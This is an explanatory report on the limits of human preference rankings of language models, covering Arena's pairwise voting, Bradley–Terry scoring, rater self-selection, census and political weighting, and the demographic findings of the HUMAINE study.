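# Limits of human preference evaluation for language models: culture, demographic coverage and census weighting

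## How people's choices become a ranking of language models

Human preference evaluation ranks language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Developers use it alongside automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Benchmarks work well for arithmetic or naming the capital of Mongolia, but much less well for a request to soften an email to a landlord, because many different replies would do and the better one depends on the reader. For requests like that, evaluators ask people, called raters, to compare answers, then use a statistical model to turn their judgments into a ranking.

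The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, before taking its present name in January 2026. AI companies routinely cite their Arena rank when they launch a model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

### What the rater does

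Arena's *How It Works* describes a pairwise comparison as the rater sees it. The rater types a prompt on any subject, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models. The rater votes for the answer that better fits the request, calls a tie, or marks both as bad. The site names the models only after the vote.

Hiding the models' names matters because a rater who knows that an answer came from a favourite company may vote for the company. Arena also lets people compare models by name, but those votes do not count toward the ranking, according to its *FAQ*. After each counted vote, the site draws a new pair of models.

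Evaluators ask people to choose between two answers, rather than score each out of ten, partly because people use scores differently. One rater might give a seven to an answer that another rater, who thinks it equally good, gives a five. Having the same person compare both answers avoids this problem, but doesn't show how much better the winner was.

### From votes to scores

The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November lists 427 models. These form 90,951 possible pairs, and voters will have compared many of them rarely or never. Turning the votes into a ranking therefore requires a rule for using votes on one pair to help rank the models in other pairs.

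The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each language model a single number, its latent skill, written θ. ("Latent" because nobody observes it directly; the votes are the only evidence for it.) The probability that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their skills. The version below, an extension known as the Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, also allows for ties. For two models A and B, let η = θ_A − θ_B. Then:

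- probability that A wins = e^η / (e^η + ν + e^(−η))
- probability of a tie = ν / (e^η + ν + e^(−η))
- probability that B wins = e^(−η) / (e^η + ν + e^(−η))

Here e is the constant, about 2.718, and ν (the Greek letter nu) controls how common ties are. When the two models are equally skilled, η is 0 and the probability of a tie is ν / (2 + ν). A ν of 0.2 therefore gives ties in 9% of comparisons, and a ν of 2 gives ties in half of them. Textbook versions without ties often use a scale on which the same gap is twice as large, so a difference of 0.3 here corresponds to 0.6 there.

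Suppose A is slightly better than B, with η = 0.3 and ν = 0.2. Then e^0.3 is 1.350, e^(−0.3) is 0.741, and the three terms add up to 2.291. Dividing each term by that sum gives a 58.9% chance that A wins, an 8.7% chance of a tie and a 32.3% chance that B wins. If a win earns one point and a tie half a point, A's expected score from a comparison with B is 0.589 + 0.087/2 = 0.633 points, and B's is 0.367.

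In practice the evaluator has the votes and must estimate the skills from them. With two models, if A wins 59 comparisons out of 100, B wins 32 and 9 are ties, then η is half the natural logarithm of 59/32, or 0.31, and ν is 9 divided by the square root of 59 × 32, or 0.21. With many models, a computer searches for the set of skills that makes the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between skills matter, so the evaluator must also fix a zero point, for instance by setting the average skill to 0.

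Models that have never met become comparable through shared opponents. If A stands 0.3 above B and B stands 0.2 above C, the formula puts A 0.5 above C whether or not any rater ever saw the two together. Adding up the expected points against every opponent then gives each model's score:

| Model | Points against A | Points against B | Points against C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.633 | 0.712 | 1.345 |
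| B | 0.367 | – | 0.590 | 0.957 |
| C | 0.288 | 0.410 | – | 0.698 |

The highest possible score is the number of opponents, which is 2 here. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports scores of this kind for 28 models in the HUMAINE study, so the highest possible score there is 27.

Arena reports skill on a different scale, borrowed from chess's Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. The gap of 0.3 in the worked case would be about 104 Arena points. In November the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527 points, 7 more than the second and 34 more than the fifteenth. Leaving ties aside, those leads mean winning 51% of comparisons with the second model and 55% with the fifteenth. These differences are small enough that a modest change in who votes could reorder the leading models.

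### One skill score for every rater

The formula has a term for each language model but none for the rater, so when two raters vote differently on the same pair, the Bradley–Terry model treats their disagreement as chance, like two tosses of the same weighted coin. That is reasonable if everyone leans the same way and individual votes are noisy, but it fails when groups of raters lean in opposite directions.

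In an invented example, A leads B by 0.5 among younger raters and trails B by 0.5 among older raters, with ν still at 0.2. A's expected score is then 0.712 points from a younger rater and 0.288 from an older one. If half the votes come from each group, A averages 0.5 and the fitted skills are equal. The models therefore tie in the ranking, as if people had no preference between them, although every rater in the example has one.

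The mix of raters now determines the order, even though no one's preferences change. If 70% of the votes come from younger raters, A averages 0.585 points and ranks first. If 30% do, A averages 0.415 and ranks second.

Voters often disagree about which of two models is better. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models and found that most decisive votes cancel out, each offset by a vote for the other model in the pair. The overall ranking gave the actual winner at least a 70% chance of winning in only 10.3% of votes.

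Neither figure proves that groups disagree. If all raters shared a slight lean toward A and their votes split 55 to 45, 90 of every 100 votes would cancel out. Such close splits are common because Arena deliberately matches models of similar strength. Moondra and colleagues also found that votes agree far more when grouped by language. This is better evidence, because chance alone would not produce that pattern so consistently.

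### Arena and its voters

The mix of raters can decide the order, so it matters who votes on Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the platform, describes a free website open to all users, and the site still works that way. Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) requires users to be 18 or old enough to sign a contract, and it forbids paid or bad-faith votes. Only some features require an account. Within these rules, people may vote as often as they like.

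Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November is based on 9,241,799 votes. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, wrote in *$100M in eight months* that by June 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes across all its leaderboards, which also cover images, video and code, and had over 10 million visitors a month.

Much less is known about the people who vote. Arena said in January 2026 that it had users in 150 countries. Its FAQ describes a "diverse global community" ranging from AI enthusiasts and students to everyday users, and its company page describes "builders, researchers, and creative professionals". None of these descriptions gives shares by age, sex, education or country. Outsiders cannot work out the shares either, because the public vote data that Moondra and colleagues used include the time, language and type of task but do not identify voters. For the same reason,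 outsiders cannot tell how many different people cast the votes.

Arena (2026) provides one indirect clue about who votes. Its separate ranking for prompts about software and IT services rests on 3,086,586 votes, a third of the text total. Software probably accounts for less than a third of what the general public asks chatbots. But Arena's figure describes prompts rather than voters, so a small number of programmers who vote constantly could account for much of it.

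Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site may include new and leading models in comparisons more often than others, and it reweights the votes so that this uneven sampling does not bias the scores. Neither the policy nor the FAQ describes any adjustment for who votes. Singh and colleagues argued in 2025 that private testing of unreleased models and unequal access to Arena's data distort the ranking regardless of who votes.

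### Self-selection

Arena's voters are self-selected, meaning they decide whether to take part and how much. Self-selection skews the ranking only when people's reasons for taking part are related to their preferences, for example if people who use chatbots for code prefer terse answers and also vote more. If programmers liked the same answers as everyone else, a site full of programmers would produce the same ranking as a random sample of the public.

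Angelopoulos compares voting on Arena to democracy and calls it "the mechanism that allows us to represent people". The comparison is weak on representation, because Arena has no register of eligible voters and a keen user can vote hundreds of times. An election gives each eligible voter one vote, and its register at least makes low turnout among the young visible.

The FAQ also says that the leaderboard becomes "more reliable and representative" as users vote more. More votes do make it more reliable, but they don't make it more representative if the mix of voters stays the same. In the invented case above, suppose the public is half younger and half older, so that the correct average for A is 0.5, but 70% of the votes come from younger raters, which raises the expected average to 0.585. Arena lists a model once it has at least 1,000 votes. A sample of that size would put A's average within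 about 0.03 of 0.585. A million votes would put it within about 0.001 of 0.585, but would not bring it closer to 0.5.

Published margins of error also don't account for an unrepresentative group of voters. In a November 2025 post on its ranking method, Arena said it gives each model a "rank spread", the best and worst places the model could hold given the statistical uncertainty in all the scores. The best place, for instance, is one plus the number of models whose whole margin of error lies above the model's own. The spread accounts for chance in which votes arrived, but not for a skew in who cast them.

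Participants in small academic surveys can be self-selected too. Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, asked volunteers to compare pairs of unnamed models, drawn from a set of 18, in Danish. Each volunteer picked at least three prompts from a pool of 100, read the answers side by side and named the better model. The 477 responses went into a Bradley–Terry ranking.

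Their ranking agreed fairly well with an automated benchmark of Danish language and knowledge that the same researchers had built, with a correlation of about 0.8. The volunteers were clearly responding to real differences in how well the models handled Danish. But this agreement doesn't show whether other Danes would choose the same way. People who volunteer to test language models may be keener on the technology than most Danes, and may want different things from an answer.

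The result of such a survey depends on whom the evaluators asked and how they weighted the answers, and it may not hold for people whom nobody asked. In the invented case, 70% of the raters were younger people. Counting each older rater's vote more heavily can bring A's average from 0.585 back to 0.5, provided that the older people who took part vote like the older people who did not. Weighting cannot help if no one from a given country took part, because there are no votes from that country to count more heavily. Applying the ranking there means assuming that its people would have voted like the people who took part.

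## Deciding whose preferences the ranking should describe

A ranking of language models describes the preferences of some group of people, called the target population. An evaluator needs to name that group before recruiting anyone, because it determines whom to recruit and which population figures to use when weighting their votes. The right group depends on who will use the ranking and for what.

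### Five possible populations

All adults in a country are the natural choice when a decision will reach everyone, as when a government picks a model for a public website. Census figures describe this population well, but a ranking weighted to them counts every adult equally, including those who never use a chatbot. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that 49% ever use one. Roughly seven in ten non-users said they were unlikely to start within a year. More than a third of the weight in a census-weighted US ranking therefore goes to people who don't use chatbots and think they are unlikely to start soon.

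Non-users' preferences may still be worth counting. Many non-users already read text written by language models. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results. Some non-users may also avoid chatbots because the answers suit them badly, and a ranking based only on users would not show that. However, a non-user who takes part in an evaluation gives a first impression, which might change with practice.

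Current chatbot users are a better target for someone choosing a general-purpose assistant. The evaluator then has to decide whether a user is someone who has ever used a chatbot, has used one in the last three months, or uses one daily, since these are different groups. The evaluator also has to decide whether to count each person once or each conversation once. Arena counts every vote, so its ranking is closer to a count of conversations, which gives the heaviest users the most weight.

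A company improving its own chatbot will usually care most about that chatbot's users. It has an advantage over everyone else because it can see from its records how often people use the chatbot and sometimes who they are.

The people affected by a language model are often not the ones using it. If a housing office uses a model to draft letters, clerks see the drafts, but the letters affect tenants. Using AI at work is common. About 55% of US workers have used it on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). No census counts the people affected by this use, so the housing office would have to take its population figures from its own list of tenants.

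A developer who calls a model the best in the world, without qualification, is making a claim about the preferences of the world's population. India and China have more than a third of that population and the United States about 4%, so American raters would have little influence on a ranking weighted by world population.

### How chatbot users differ from other adults

Use varies more with age than with most other characteristics. The table combines each age group's approximate share of US adults with its rate of use, taken from Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), which draws on the same February survey. Each group's share of users is the product of these two figures divided by the sum of the products for all groups.

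| Age | Share of all adults | Ever use a chatbot | Share of users | Share of daily users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 66% | 27% | 26% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 61% | 42% | 49% |
| 50–64 | 23% | 42% | 20% | 18% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 23% | 11% | 7% |

People aged 65 and over make up nearly a quarter of adults but about 11% of users and about 7% of daily users. The age mix also varies by product. By the same calculation, people aged 50 and over make up about 38% of Copilot's American users, 29% of ChatGPT's and 19% of Claude's, though the Claude figure is rough because so few older people use it.

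Education matters about as much. In the UK, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 people aged 16 and over between November 2025 and March 2026. It found that 59% had used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) in the previous three months. The figure was 75% for people with a degree, 48% for those with other qualifications and 19% for those with none. The gap in the United States is similar but narrower. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 78% of graduates used AI in their personal lives in November 2025, against 50% of people who had at most finished high school. Part of the education gap reflects age, especially in the UK, where people without qualifications tend to be older. An evaluator who wants a ranking to describe users' preferences therefore needs usage rates for each combination of age and education,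 which none of these published summaries gives.

Chatbot use in the US also varies with income. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of upper-income adults use chatbots, compared with 41% of lower-income adults. Use hardly differs by party, at 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats, counting people who lean toward each party. Switching the target population from all adults to users would therefore change its age mix a great deal but barely affect the balance between the parties.

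AI use differs even more between countries. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 48% of people aged 16 to 74 in Denmark used generative AI in 2025, compared with 18% in Romania. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates AI use among working-age people at 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, 31.3% in the United States and 17.8% worldwide.

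Microsoft's American figure is far below Pew's 49% largely because the two measure different things. Pew asks adults whether they ever use a chatbot. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft scales up anonymised activity on its own platforms to estimate use among everyone aged 15 to 64. Its coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Surveys of the same country can also differ. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that 54% of UK adults use AI tools, five points below DSIT's figure, which also covers image generators and workplace systems. An evaluator comparing countries should take all the user shares from one source.

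### The same votes with different winners

These differences can change which model wins. Suppose model A averages 0.58 points per comparison with model B among people under 50 and 0.38 among people aged 50 and over, with a tie worth half a point as before. These averages are invented, but the age mixes below come from the Pew figures.

| Target population | Share under 50 | A's average | Winner |
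|---|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 54% | 0.488 | B |
| Copilot users | 62% | 0.504 | A |
| All chatbot users | 69% | 0.518 | A |
| Daily chatbot users | 75% | 0.530 | A |

For all adults, A's win rate is 0.54 × 0.58 + 0.46 × 0.38 = 0.488. A wins in any population where people under 50 make up more than 60%, and B wins where they make up less. Both results are correct because they describe the preferences of different populations.

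The table assumes that users and non-users of the same age vote alike. That may well be wrong, since a 70-year-old who uses a chatbot every day is unusual for that age and may want different things from an answer. An evaluator can check this by asking each rater how often they use chatbots and comparing the votes within each age group.

### What the US and UK censuses ask

An evaluator who wants a ranking to describe the preferences of all adults needs reference counts, which are reliable figures for how many people belong to each group. "Census data" is a loose name for several sources of these counts.

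The United States census, held every ten years, collects only basic information. In 2020 it covered age, sex, Hispanic origin, race, household relationships and home ownership. Data on education and income come from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million addresses a year. The UK has three censuses. England and Wales held a joint one in 2021, Northern Ireland held its own the same year, and Scotland followed in 2022.

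| Characteristic | US Census Bureau | UK censuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | Yes, as two questions: Hispanic origin and race | Yes, as one question on ethnic group |
| Sex | Yes: male or female | Yes: male or female |
| Gender identity | No | Voluntary question in England, Wales and Scotland |
| Education | Yes, in the American Community Survey | Yes |
| Income | Yes, in the American Community Survey | No |
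| Religion | No | Yes |
| Party support | No | No |

The US race question lists White, Black or African American, American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander, and "some other race". People may tick more than one. England and Wales use 19 categories in five broad groups: Asian, Black, Mixed, White and Other. Scotland and Northern Ireland use their own lists.

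The Census Bureau asks about Hispanic origin separately from race, so a person can be recorded as both Hispanic and Black. HUMAINE recruited Americans as Hispanic, Asian, African American or White. Anyone weighting those groups needs a rule for people who fit more than one, and the choice of rule affects the groups' population shares. Gottfried and colleagues count Hispanic people of any race as Hispanic, and count others as White, Black or Asian only if they report a single race.

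The gaps in the table limit which characteristics an evaluator can weight in both countries. Census figures cover religion only in the UK and income only in the US. US law bars the Census Bureau from requiring anyone to disclose their religious beliefs, so American pollsters take their religion figures from other surveys. England and Wales have gender identity figures, but these make a poor target for weighting. The Office for National Statistics downgraded their official status in 2024 because some people, particularly those less fluent in English, may have misread the question.

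Some of the counts are also updated more often than others. The American Community Survey provides new figures on education and ethnicity every year. In the UK, statisticians update the age and sex totals every year, but full census detail on ethnicity and qualifications comes once a decade.

### Where political weights can come from

Neither country's census asks which party people support, so an evaluator who groups raters by politics must find the population shares elsewhere. There are three main sources.

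Voter files are lists of registered voters that each US state compiles. They show which elections each person voted in and, in roughly 30 states, the party the person registered with, but not how they voted. They omit people who haven't registered. The UK electoral register does not record party.

Election results are exact and available in both countries. In April 2026, the polling company Opinium ran a UK poll for King's College London and weighted its 2,000 respondents to the results of the 2024 general election and the referendum on leaving the European Union, as well as to characteristics such as age and education. This works when raters report how they voted. But election results cover only people who voted, and they go out of date as support shifts. Reform UK won 14% of the vote in July 2024 and was leading national polls within a year.

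Reference surveys are large, careful surveys that other researchers use as benchmarks. They can include non-voters and ask about current party support, though they have sampling error and some people decline to answer. Gottfried and colleagues take party support from the 2025 National Public Opinion Reference Survey, broken down by age and by ethnicity. They also weight to turnout and the vote in the 2024 presidential election, using a national voter registry to check whether people who say they voted did so.

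When raters are grouped by the party they support now, a reference survey is usually the best source for the weights. Using election results instead can change which party gets more weight. In Gottfried and colleagues' weighted sample, 49% are Democrats or lean Democratic and 45% are Republicans or lean Republican, but in the 2024 election Donald Trump won 49.8% of the vote and Kamala Harris 48.3%.

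The treatment of independents makes a bigger difference. Only about 6% of that weighted sample falls outside the two parties, because the survey assigns people who lean toward a party to that party. When Gallup asks Americans for their affiliation without assigning leaners, more than 40% call themselves independents. Suppose A averages 0.53 points against B among both Democrats and Republicans, and 0.40 among raters who chose "independent" from a simple list. With independents at 43% of the population, A averages 0.474 and loses. An evaluator who mistakenly used 6% would get 0.522 and declare A the winner. To avoid this error, the evaluator has to ask raters about their affiliation in the same way as the survey that produced the population figures.

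Readers can't check this from HUMAINE's documents. Petrova and colleagues describe weighting age, ethnicity and politics all by "census data", and name no other source for politics. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, an account of the project by the company that ran it, also describes reweighting each demographic group to its "actual prevalence in census data". But no census figure exists for supporters of the Democrats or Reform UK. The political weights must therefore come from another source, and nobody can tell without knowing it how independents were defined or which year the weights describe.

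For its UK political groups, HUMAINE recruited supporters of the Conservatives, Labour, the Liberal Democrats, the Greens and Reform UK. This leaves out people who support no party and supporters of the Scottish National Party, Plaid Cymru and Northern Ireland's parties. Shares that add up to 100% across the five groups therefore describe supporters of those parties, not all UK adults.

### Planned changes to the questions

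The main change planned in the United States concerns ethnicity. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets standards for federal statistics, told agencies to merge the race and Hispanic-origin questions into one. It also told them to add a category for Middle Eastern or North African people, whom the 1997 standard counted as White, and gave them until 2029 to comply. Officials said in late 2025 that they were reviewing the new standard, so it may change again before the 2030 census.

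If the new question goes ahead, the measured share of White Americans will probably fall even if the population stays the same. A ranking weighted to the new figures could then change for reasons unrelated to the language models or anyone's preferences.

The next census of England and Wales is due in 2031, and the Office for National Statistics began consulting on its topics in autumn 2025. Until the questions are final, evaluators can prepare for possible changes by recording raters' ethnicity in more detail than they currently need. Evaluators who ask American raters separately about Hispanic origin, race and Middle Eastern or North African descent can later regroup the answers to approximate either version of the US question.

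## Recruiting raters by demographic group: the HUMAINE study

After choosing a target population, an evaluator has to find raters from every part of it. The HUMAINE study recruited set numbers of people by age, ethnicity and politics in the United States and the United Kingdom, whereas Arena takes whoever visits its site. Petrova and colleagues presented the study at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations.

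All three authors work for Prolific, which runs an opt-in panel of people who sign up to take online studies for pay. Researchers and AI companies pay Prolific for access to them, so the company benefits if evaluators decide that an open website isn't good enough. Prolific also names Google, whose model came first in the study, among the organisations that use its service. Raters did not know which models they were comparing. The authors released the votes, so outsiders can recalculate the ranking.

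### Filling 22 groups

HUMAINE divided its recruitment into 22 strata, groups for which it sought a set number of raters.

| Demographic axis | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–34, 35–54, 55 and over | 18–34, 35–54, 55 and over |
| Ethnicity | Hispanic, Asian, African American, White | Asian, Black, White, Other |
| Politics | Democrat, Republican, Independent | Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green, Reform UK |

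Prolific aimed for about 1,000 people in each stratum, regardless of the group's share of the population. Equal targets give more precise results for small groups. About 4% of people in the UK are Black, so a random sample of 12,000, the combined target for the 12 UK strata, would include about 480 Black raters. If their preferences split evenly between two models, the margin of error would be 4.5 percentage points, compared with 3.1 points for 1,000 raters.

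The disadvantage is that the sample no longer resembles the UK population. Green supporters and Black raters are heavily overrepresented, so the evaluator has to correct for this by weighting.

HUMAINE's strata overlap because each describes a single characteristic, whereas textbook stratified sampling places each person in only one stratum. A 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat belongs to three of HUMAINE's strata and could do the task once for each, for full payment each time. In the analysis, each of that person's votes provides information about all three groups. This probably explains why Petrova and colleagues report between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons per stratum, although dividing the study's total evenly among the 22 strata would give only 1,090 each.

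Overlapping strata let a study cover more groups on the same budget, but they don't control how many raters belong to each combination of groups. The Reform UK stratum could fill up with White supporters, and the study ended with only 26 comparisons from Black supporters of that party.

### What raters did

Each rater picked a topic from their own life and typed into a single box. The website sent every message to two unnamed models and showed their answers side by side. Raters could vote after three turns, though half the conversations ran to six or more. The task typically took 15 minutes. At the study's rate of £9 an hour, that is about £2.25 per comparison, or roughly £54,000 in pay for the whole study, before Prolific's fees and the cost of running the models.

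Sending the same messages to both models keeps the two conversations comparable, but one follow-up can't always suit both, for example when one model replies with a question and the other with a full answer. Raters also watched the answers appear as the models produced them, so a model may have lost votes for being slow.

GPT-4o mini monitored the conversations for signs of low effort, such as one-word messages or repeated pasting, and warned raters when it found any. The study removed raters who received three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample.

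Most people asked everyday questions. Petrova and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to classify the conversations, and it labelled 71.5% as information seeking, 10.5% as personal advice and 2.4% as technical assistance. The most common subject was health. On Arena, a third of text votes concern software and IT. If the HUMAINE and Arena rankings disagree, the cause could be the different questions rather than the raters' demographics.

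At the end, raters answered five questions, each time choosing one model or a tie. The questions covered:

- task performance and reasoning
- communication style
- how smoothly the conversation flowed
- trust, ethics and safety
- the overall winner

The first four came from a pilot in which 514 Americans rated six models on 30 scales. The researchers used factor analysis, a method for finding ratings that rise and fall together, to reduce the 30 scales to four.

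The study's headline figure of 119,890 judgements counts each of the five answers separately, so it represents 23,978 comparisons. The five answers are also far from independent. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, an update with data up to June 2026, reports that a single factor explains 65% of the variation in them. Most raters seem to have formed a general impression that influenced their other answers.

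The study chose pairs of models adaptively, using a method based on TrueSkill, a rating system from online gaming. The method keeps a running estimate of each model's skill and picks the pairs whose outcomes are most uncertain. This avoids paying for lopsided comparisons, but strong models are mostly compared with other strong models, so their raw win rates understate how good they are. HUMAINE chose the pairs separately within each stratum, then pooled all the votes and fitted an extended Bradley–Terry model.

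### Which models won

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among the 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came second. Behind it, Magistral Medium from the French company Mistral and two Grok models from xAI were too close to rank with confidence, as were many models further down.

The 95.6% is the share of plausible sets of model skills, given the votes, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first. Like Arena's rank spread, it accounts only for chance in the votes. People on Prolific's panel may also prefer different models from other people of the same age, ethnicity and politics, and the figure doesn't account for that.

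Some models ranked very differently from one question to another. Grok 3 was second on task performance but eighth on communication style and on conversation flow. Magistral Medium was second on conversation flow and twelfth on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues report in their results section that Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on every question, but in their discussion they give first place on communication style to DeepSeek.

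Raters called a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. The models may have been about equally trustworthy, or the conversations may have given raters nothing to judge, since a recipe, for example, reveals little about a model's ethics. Petrova and colleagues suggest testing trust, ethics and safety with set scenarios, such as requests for high-stakes advice.

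### How the groups differed

HUMAINE measures disagreement by rank shift, the difference between a model's rank in one group and its overall rank. The average absolute shift across models and groups was 2.8 places for age, 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity.

Magistral Medium shows the age difference most clearly. Among raters aged 18 to 34, it ranked first in the US and second in the UK. Among those aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older raters, ranking first among them in both countries.

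Older raters also called more ties. For the overall winner, the share of ties rose from 9.7% in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest. With about 4,000 comparisons in each age group across the two countries, that gap is about four times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error), so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. On task performance, ties rose from 32% to 39%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people find it harder to tell the models apart on usefulness, but older people may instead be more willing to call a tie when they have only a slight preference.

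The topics make the age results harder to explain. If younger raters asked for workout plans and older raters asked about arthritis, they could rank the models differently without having different tastes. This matters to a developer trying to work out what to change, but not to an evaluator who only wants to know which model serves older people best, since older people's topics are part of what they want from a chatbot. Prolific's original account of the project lists the interaction between topics and demographics as a subject for future work.

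Petrova and colleagues conclude that a single overall leaderboard is not enough because it hides these differences. Prolific's original account was more restrained, describing the group differences as "not large enough to fundamentally alter the top-level rankings". The two statements are compatible, since someone choosing a chatbot for the general public would probably have picked Gemini 2.5 Pro either way, but might have picked Magistral Medium for young Americans.

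### How far ranks would shift by chance

Each group supplies a limited number of votes, so ranks differ between groups even when their preferences are the same. Two random halves of one group would also produce slightly different rankings. Petrova and colleagues do not give a noise baseline, the average shift that chance alone would produce, so a shift of 2.8 places is hard to interpret.

A rough calculation suggests the baseline could be large. Suppose a stratum has 2,000 comparisons. Each involves two of the 28 models, so each model appears about 143 times. With ties in 10% of comparisons, each model's average score has a standard error of 0.47/√143, or about 4 percentage points.

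To convert this into places, we need to know how close together the models are. In July 2026, when the ranking covered 54 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, in 27th place, won 43% of comparisons with GPT-5.2 Chat, in 11th (Bhatia, 2026, *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*). That is 7 percentage points below an even split, across a gap of 16 places, or a little under half a point per place. If the original 28 models covered a similar range, neighboring models were about one point apart. The average chance error is about 0.8 times the standard error, or 3.2 points here, which is enough to move a model in the middle of the table by about three places.

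That is as large as the whole shift for age. The true baseline for HUMAINE is probably lower, because the study used partial pooling instead of ranking each group separately. Partial pooling pulls a group's estimates toward the overall average, which removes some of the noise. The published figures don't show how much.

Even so, the age differences are probably real. The strata are similar in size, so if chance were the main cause, age, politics and ethnicity should all show similar shifts. Magistral Medium also did worse with older raters in both countries, which had separate raters. However, subtracting the 1.3 places for ethnicity from the 2.8 for age would not isolate the real effect. HUMAINE's method pools less on an axis where it finds larger differences, so more noise remains in the age estimates than in the ethnicity estimates. The authors also picked Magistral Medium as an example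 from 28 models, and a striking example tends to exaggerate the typical difference.

The evidence that politics matters more than ethnicity is much weaker. Prolific originally described disagreement as "moderate" between ethnic groups and "low" between political groups, when the study had about 11% fewer comparisons and one fewer model. The published paper reverses that order. Prolific may have measured disagreement differently earlier, but a gap of 0.2 places is too small to rely on.

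To measure the baseline for age, an evaluator can randomly reassign the age groups among raters in the same country, refit the whole ranking model and record the average rank shift. Because the shuffled groups have no real age differences, any shift comes from chance. Repeating this a few hundred times gives a range to compare with the real result. If the shuffled shifts mostly fell between 0.8 and 1.6 places, for instance, a real result of 2.8 would be strong evidence of an age difference, while 1.3 would be consistent with chance. The evaluator should shuffle the labels between people rather than between individual votes, so that each person's votes stay together.

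Reporting differences in win rate alongside ranks would also help. When several models have similar win rates, one can fall five places even if its win rate has barely changed.

### People or submissions

Petrova and colleagues report 23,404 participants, but this may not be the number of different people. The study allowed people to take part once for each stratum they belonged to, and to return for later rounds with new pairs of models. The project's documents give these totals:

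| Document | Participants | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Petrova and colleagues, early abstract | 21,352 | not given |
| Prolific, original account | over 20,000 | 21,352 |
| Petrova and colleagues, published paper | 23,404 | 23,978 |
| Prolific, June 2026 update | 23,707 | about 58,000 |

The number of participants in the early abstract is the same as the number of completed sets of feedback in Prolific's account. That account also reports two conversations per participant, as one comparison requires. So "participant" seems to mean one completed task in both documents.

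The published number of participants is also in doubt. If it counts each person once, at most 574 of the 23,978 comparisons came from someone taking part again, which is surprisingly few for a study that paid people to return. By June 2026 the number of comparisons had more than doubled, but the number of participants had risen by only 303. The June data appear to include the original votes, since Prolific uses the June data to compare mid-2025 with 2026. Either almost all the new comparisons came from earlier participants or, as seems more likely, the published total counted some people more than once. A count of unique participant IDs would settle the question.

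Some people voted more than once, which makes the evidence slightly weaker than it looks because one person's votes reflect the same tastes. HUMAINE's ranking model adjusts for raters' demographic groups but not for individual raters. If people made 2.5 comparisons each and votes by the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the results would be 1 + 1.5 × 0.05 = 1.075 times as large, and the margins of error about 4% wider. The effect grows if a few people contribute many votes. In the June data, 2,386 raters had made at least five comparisons. Repeat voting is unlikely to have changed which model came first, but a report should still give the number of people and the number of submissions separately.

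### The ranking in 2026

HUMAINE has continued to add models. In June 2026, Prolific ranked 51, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which originally ranked first, was fifth.

In July, Bhatia reported the results for OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, which Prolific had tested within a day of their launch. Terra, built for everyday business tasks, came 27th of 54. Sol, built for difficult reasoning and long projects, came 38th despite the family's strong benchmark results in coding and security. Bhatia's explanation is that few raters ask for anything that would test those abilities. About four in ten votes on task performance are ties, so many comparisons depend on conversational style.

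Bhatia warns that about 1,100 comparisons per model are enough to place a model in a tier but not to determine its exact rank. By the same arithmetic as before, the margin of error is about 2.8 percentage points either way, or six places in the middle of the table. Terra's average rank was 24th among US groups and 27th among UK groups. Each country supplied only part of the votes, so chance could easily produce this three-place gap.

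The June update also appears to weaken the case for the original emphasis on demographics. Prolific found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the variation in which qualities people weigh and how readily they choose a winner. Yet DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's leading Qwen model ranked three or four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus models and OpenAI's chat models ranked three or four places higher in the UK.

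Both findings can be true because ranks magnify small differences. In the middle of the July table, four places amount to less than two percentage points in win rate. Even a large gap between groups explains little about individuals. If 55% of younger raters and 45% of older raters prefer model A, and the groups are equal in size, age explains 1% of the variation in votes. Age would barely help to predict a rater's vote, but the two groups would still choose different winners.

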